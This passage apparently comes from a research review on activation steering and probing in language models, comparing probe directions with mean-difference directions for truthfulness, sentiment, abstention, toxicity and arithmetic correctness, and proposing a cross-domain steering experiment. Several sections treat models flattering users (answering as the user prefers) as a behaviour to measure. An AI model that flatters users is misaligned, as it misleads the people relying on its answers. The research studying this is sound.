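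Repeating the experiment with flattery as the measured behaviour would help separate the explanations. If the general direction reduces flattery, the choice of test caused much of its poor result. Until then, the evidence doesn't support Ying and colleagues' suggestion that reliable control requires domain-specific directions, because it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and one kind of question, and the differences are small.

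### The best detector is rarely the best steering direction

The weak effects may also come from how the directions were fitted. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models with the directions they had tested as probes. They measured how much steering raised the probability of a true answer relative to the best false one, and the probability of positive words relative to negative ones.

Directions can differ in how much they disturb the model, so Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed it equally. They measured the disturbance by steering the model on 200 neutral sentences and averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities for the next token. This matches the size of the change better than using vectors of equal length, though equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the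 task.

In the main experiments, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the layer also varied. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

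Ying and colleagues took their INLP directions from classifiers trained to detect truth. If those classifiers had a light penalty on large weights, the directions probably lay far from the mean difference and were poor choices for steering. Their small effects could then be due to the fitting method rather than how the model uses truth. Steering with each domain's mean difference would be a fairer test.

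Sadeghi and Becker also show why random directions matter as a control. They steered models towards "unknown", using the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table gives the percentage-point rise in how often the model declined to answer.

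| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The random directions had a much smaller effect on abstention, so the "unknown" direction does influence it. But the results don't show that steering towards "unknown" recovers hidden knowledge. Among questions that the model got wrong at first and right in another sample, this steering corrected 11% of the errors in Llama, compared with 6% for a random direction. In the other two models, random directions corrected more errors than the "unknown" direction did. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, too few for any of these differences to mean much.

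### When a readable concept doesn't control the output

Palit and colleagues compared the components that produce a probe's score with those that produce the model's next token. They approximated the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B with many simple features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each input, they traced which features raised the probe score and which raised the probability of the next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one set or those that appeared in both.

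| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features reduced the score by more than half without changing the next token, and removing the output-only features did the opposite. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce an output.

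This conclusion is much weaker for truthfulness. Removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the truthfulness score and changed the next token in two thirds of cases, so the components that matter most to the probe also affect the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. The next token is also a poor measure of whether a model uses truth, because the word that follows a statement often doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Asking the model a question such as "Is this statement true?" would be a better test.

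In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could read correctness from a model with probes, but couldn't use that concept to improve the model's answers. They trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target by arithmetic, backtracking whenever it reached a dead end. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94.

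They then steered the model with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised to make a correct final answer more likely. In one comparison on 256 problems, steering attention heads with the mean difference corrected five wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong. The optimised vectors corrected five and made three wrong, while probe directions applied to all 22 heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Changing the layer, token, strength or sign did not consistently improve the results.

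Steering did affect the model, though, including how often it backtracked. A model might use a correctness signal to decide whether to backtrack, in which case pushing that signal towards "correct" would make it continue even with an approach that will fail. So a model can use a direction even if steering along it doesn't improve accuracy. Similarly, adding a truth direction while a model processes "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" might make it judge the sentence true, but there is no reason to expect it to become more accurate about where Hanoi is. The test therefore has to measure a behaviour that steering would change if the model used the direction.

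### Steering across domains

A causal test of whether a direction is domain-general would involve steering the model with a direction from one domain and measuring its behaviour in every other domain. Ying and colleagues cite a limited result from Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who found that steering vectors derived from flattery data slightly changed performance on TruthfulQA. The earlier evidence for other concepts was mixed. Emotion vectors from stories and from pictures had similar steering effects, but maps for hierarchies often failed outside their own domain.

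The full experiment would produce a table like the transfer matrix:

1. Choose a behaviour in each domain that should depend on truth. For geography and arithmetic, this could be the log probability of judging a statement true minus that of judging it false. For flattery, it could be the log probability of the model's original answer minus that of the answer the user prefers.
2. Compute the mean difference for each domain. Use separate examples to choose a layer at which each direction changes behaviour in its own domain.
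3. Set the strength of each direction so that all of them have the same side effect on neutral text.
4. Add and subtract every direction in every domain, and record the change in behaviour.
5. Repeat with random directions, with a direction for an unrelated concept such as sentiment, and with a direction for text likelihood.

If "true" is always the right answer for a true statement, a direction that only makes the word "true" more likely will seem to work across domains. Half the prompts should therefore use different answer words or ask whether the statement is false.

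The invented three-domain example shows what this experiment could add. The mean differences were (1, 3, 0) for geography, (1, 2, 0) for arithmetic and (1, 0, 4) for flattery. Suppose that in one model, the answers in every domain depend only on the first coordinate, which all three domains share. In another, geography and arithmetic answers depend only on the second coordinate, and flattery answers only on the third. The activations are identical in both models, so every probe and every transfer score is identical too. Steering by a distance of 1 gives different results:

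| Direction added | First model, every domain | Second model, geography and arithmetic | Second model, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0.24 | 0 | 0.97 |

In the first model, the geography direction changes flattery as much as it changes geography, even though a geography probe has an AUROC of only 0.59 on flattery. In the second model, the geography direction has no effect on flattery.

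Erasure could miss this difference. If noise is equal in every direction, erasing truth with geography data changes the mean difference for flattery from (1, 0, 4) to (0.9, −0.3, 4). The gap in the first coordinate shrinks by only a tenth, so the first model's answers on flattery would hardly change, even though they depend entirely on a coordinate that flattery shares with geography.
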